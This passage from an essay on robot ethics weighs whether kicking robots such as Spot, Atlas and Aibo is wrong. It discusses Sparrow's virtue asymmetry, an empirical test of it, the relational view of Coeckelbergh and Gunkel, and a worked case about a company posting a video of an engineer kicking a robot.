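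Real tests can be harder to classify. An engineer who slides a box out of Atlas's reach is testing whether the robot can track a moving object, but he may also find it funny. That needn't be cruel. A father who keeps moving a ball away from his toddler may be playing with her, and people can laugh at a clumsy machine without imagining that it is in distress. It would be more worrying if the engineer already had his data and kept going because the robot looked desperate.

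A kick can also be a protest. Sparrow describes a young woman on a night out in Brisbane who kicked a passing robot dog in the head. He calls her impulse "quintessentially human" and suggests that some hostility to robots in public may be healthy in a democracy when the authorities use them to watch people. Her kick may have expressed a dislike of surveillance rather than ill will towards dogs.

Sparrow denies that kindness to a robot is a virtue, even if cruelty to one is a vice. He sees nothing admirable in someone who cuddles a robot dog and gives it treats, because virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing whether there is anyone to be kind to. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes this asymmetry, arguing that vice requires practical wisdom too, since a person who sets out to harm a robot has to know where it is vulnerable.

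Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether people judge as Sparrow does. They had 146 American adults read four short stories about someone's treatment of a robot, which ranged across the group from very bad to very good. The participants rated how virtuous the person was and how permissible the action was. If Sparrow's asymmetry held, bad treatment would have lowered the virtue ratings more than equally good treatment raised them, but the curve that best fitted the ratings was symmetrical.

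This is weak evidence against Sparrow. The experimenters measured permissibility with three questions, and the answers were barely consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.288 when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Sparrow's claim is also about how we *should* judge people, so he could accept that most people judge differently and think they are mistaken.

### What people make of the robot

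Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defend a *relational view*, on which a being's moral status depends on how it enters our lives. They reject the assumption that we must find out what a robot is like inside before deciding how to treat it. As Danaher explains, they take from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas the idea that another being can "take on a face", so that we find ourselves having to respond to it. They emphasise that giving an animal a name and letting it live in our homes help to bring this about.

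An owner who counts her Aibo as one of the family has given it a place there that no laboratory prototype has. On the relational view, such attachments matter morally, whereas someone like Sharkey would look for a capacity to feel and find none. The relational view is also consistent with the reaction of viewers who felt more moral concern for Atlas after seeing it harmed, although they didn't think it any more conscious.

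Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have good reasons to distrust the usual approach to moral consideration. People tend to start from properties they have themselves, and those properties are often hard to detect in others. People have also used supposed differences in such properties to exclude women and slaves.

The relational view seems to let projection determine moral status. Viewers pitied Spot when an engineer kicked it, and many people disliked the same kind of robot when the New York police used it. If moral status depended on these reactions, a robot could lose it by changing owners. A nameless stray dog suffers as much from a kick as a pet does. Slave owners named the people they enslaved and often kept them in their houses, yet still excluded them from moral consideration.

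A defender can reply that the view concerns lasting ways of living with others, and that a burst of sympathy on YouTube isn't one. This answers the objection about Spot but not the one about the stray dog. The defender could add that the dog's pain is part of how we encounter it, but then the dog's moral standing depends largely on what it feels, and Spot would need something comparable. Danaher makes the related objection that if a robot behaved just like a human being, it would be hard to see why its lack of a name should matter.

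We can also take the relational view more modestly, as an account of how people come to care about things. On that reading it is often right, and it gives us a reason not to kick an Aibo in front of the woman who loves it, which is that doing so would hurt *her*.

### A test on film

Suppose an engineer kicks a four-legged robot in the side to check its balance controller. The robot staggers and recovers, the company posts the video, and people watch it 20 million times, roughly the figure Sparrow gives for the Spot video. The kick and the posting are separate acts, and either could be wrong without the other being wrong.

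An ethical behaviourist would accept the kick as long as the robot does little more than recover its balance. If a later model guarded its injuries and avoided the engineer for weeks, kicking it would require the kind of justification that scientists need for an experiment on a mouse. Posting the video wouldn't add to any wrong done to the robot unless the robot also behaved as though being filmed mattered to it.

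Under the indirect argument, posting the video is riskier than kicking the robot, because millions of people see the kick. If one in a million of the video's 20 million views led someone to kick a real dog, the video would lead to 20 kicks. That rate is invented. The true rate could be zero, or the video could make some viewers gentler. But the company could easily reduce the risk by filming a machine pushing the robot instead of a person.

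On Sparrow's view, the engineer's kick shows nothing bad about him if he only wants to know whether the robot will stay up. The video could still reflect badly on the company if it had edited the footage to make viewers enjoy the robot's apparent distress. It could also reflect badly on some viewers, because Sparrow thinks it is wrong to enjoy representations of cruelty.

The relational view is the hardest to apply, and Danaher notes that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel don't intend it to give clear instructions. Before the video is published, the robot may be one of several prototypes that only its engineers know. Afterwards, millions of people know it by name and some of them feel sorry for it. If those reactions count, the company gave the robot some of its moral status by publishing the video, and might have given it less if it had used an impersonal name such as Unit 7.
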